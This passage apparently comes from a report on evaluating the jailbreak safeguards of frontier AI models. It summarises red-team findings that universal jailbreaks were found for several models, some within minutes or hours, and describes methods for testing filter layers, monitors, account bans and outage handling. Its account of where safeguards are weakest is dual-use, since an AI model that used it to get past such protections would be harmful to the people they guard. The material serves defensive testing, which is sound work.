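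Another limitation is that grading errors may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the models. The automatic graders missed a third of the biological answers that human reviewers judged to be successful jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked on every request would therefore appear to work on about 67% of them and would usually miss the 75% threshold, passing less than one time in ten if the graders' mistakes were random. Grading errors can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's combinations did include ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But the errors weaken the evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are well protected in biology.

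### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The UK government's AI Security Institute attacks leading models with their developers' cooperation. Its testers can adapt their attacks, and they often know more about a system than a customer would. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak models for certain kinds of harmful request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

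That improvement is narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red-team lead describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The difference comes from how much work the company put into each. A provider therefore can't assume that a good result in biology holds for the rest of its policy, even though the same filters process all the traffic.

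The findings from 2026 mostly concern cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. The Indian Express's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* says the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

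For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It continues the search after release, and reproduces, fixes and retests reported jailbreaks. Even so, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to the launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company. Some took only hours, although the testers had extensive inside access.

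FAR.AI tried its 1,500 fixed combinations on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cybersecurity. OpenAI may have fixed some weaknesses before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July, and the institute had the advantage of inside access. But the most likely reason for most of the difference between FAR.AI's results and the institute's is that the institute's testers could adapt. A good result on the leaderboard is therefore a minimum requirement and only weak evidence of safety.

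FAR.AI and Anthropic also use different thresholds for success, so the hours and dollars from their tests aren't comparable. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first common framework for measuring the severity of jailbreaks. It covers only cybersecurity safeguards so far.

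### Removing one layer at a time

Overall results don't show which layers are stopping attacks. To find out, a provider can remove one layer, repeat the test and count how many more attacks succeed. With recorded attacks, a single run is enough to test every layer this way. The provider switches off blocking, runs every layer on every attack and stores the scores, then works out what the pipeline would have decided without any given layer. Blocking has to be off because otherwise the later layers would have nothing to score when an input filter stopped a request.

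Suppose a provider has 7,000 recorded attacks, and removing the probe lets through 70 that the full pipeline stops. The probe then adds about one percentage point of protection, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.3. If removing another filter changes nothing, that filter may be useless, or a second filter may be catching the same attacks. If the two overlap, removing both could let many attacks through, so the provider should also test removing layers in pairs. A pipeline with seven layers needs 28 calculations, seven for single layers and 21 for pairs.

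Removing a layer also removes its false alarms, so for a fair comparison the provider should make the remaining filters more sensitive until the false alarm rate returns to its previous level. If this adjustment adds more protection than the layer did, the layer isn't worth keeping.

Replays can't measure how attackers would respond to the removal of a layer. For the most important layers, the provider should give one red team the full pipeline and another the pipeline without the layer. Complete breaks are so rare that the difference between the two teams' totals will seldom be clear. Counting the single questions each team gets answered, or measuring the time to the first answer, gives more data for the same money.

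### Tests for particular layers

To measure a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless traffic to within a tenth of its value, a provider needs about 770,000 exchanges. It also needs separate samples from groups such as biologists and security researchers, whose refusals hardly affect the average. The safest start is a silent trial on live traffic. The provider can then release the pipeline to a small share of users to measure how often people retry after a block.

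Testing a conversation monitor requires attacks by people who can change direction from turn to turn, along with harmless conversations of the same length and subject. Very long conversations need a separate test. Cunningham's team cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens when comparing filters on recorded attacks, so that result doesn't cover longer ones. A provider could place the same attack at turns 5, 50 and 200 and check whether the monitor takes longer to flag the later attacks or misses them.

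The account layer is the easiest to leave out by accident. Anthropic gave its later participants access through a special model name, and FAR.AI called the models directly, so neither set of results measures how well the provider bans or links accounts. A realistic test would give a red team a budget to open ordinary accounts and tell it to divide one task among them. The provider would record how many accounts it linked, how long each account lasted and how many useful answers the team collected across all of them. The staff who review suspensions shouldn't know which accounts belong to the test.

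Engineers should rehearse outages on a copy of the system by stopping each filter in turn, slowing it down or making it return the same low score for everything. They can then check whether the pipeline blocks, delivers or hands over the answer as intended. The rehearsal should include every route to the model, such as the chat application, the programming interface and partners' cloud services, because a configuration error on one route can make even a perfect filter ineffective there.

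Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers also practise responding to new jailbreaks before release. A tester reports one without warning, and the developer measures how long it takes to reproduce the attack, retrain the filters, check them on harmless traffic and put them into use. To test whether the fix works on more than the reported wording, the developer can have several testers each start from a slightly different version of the jailbreak.
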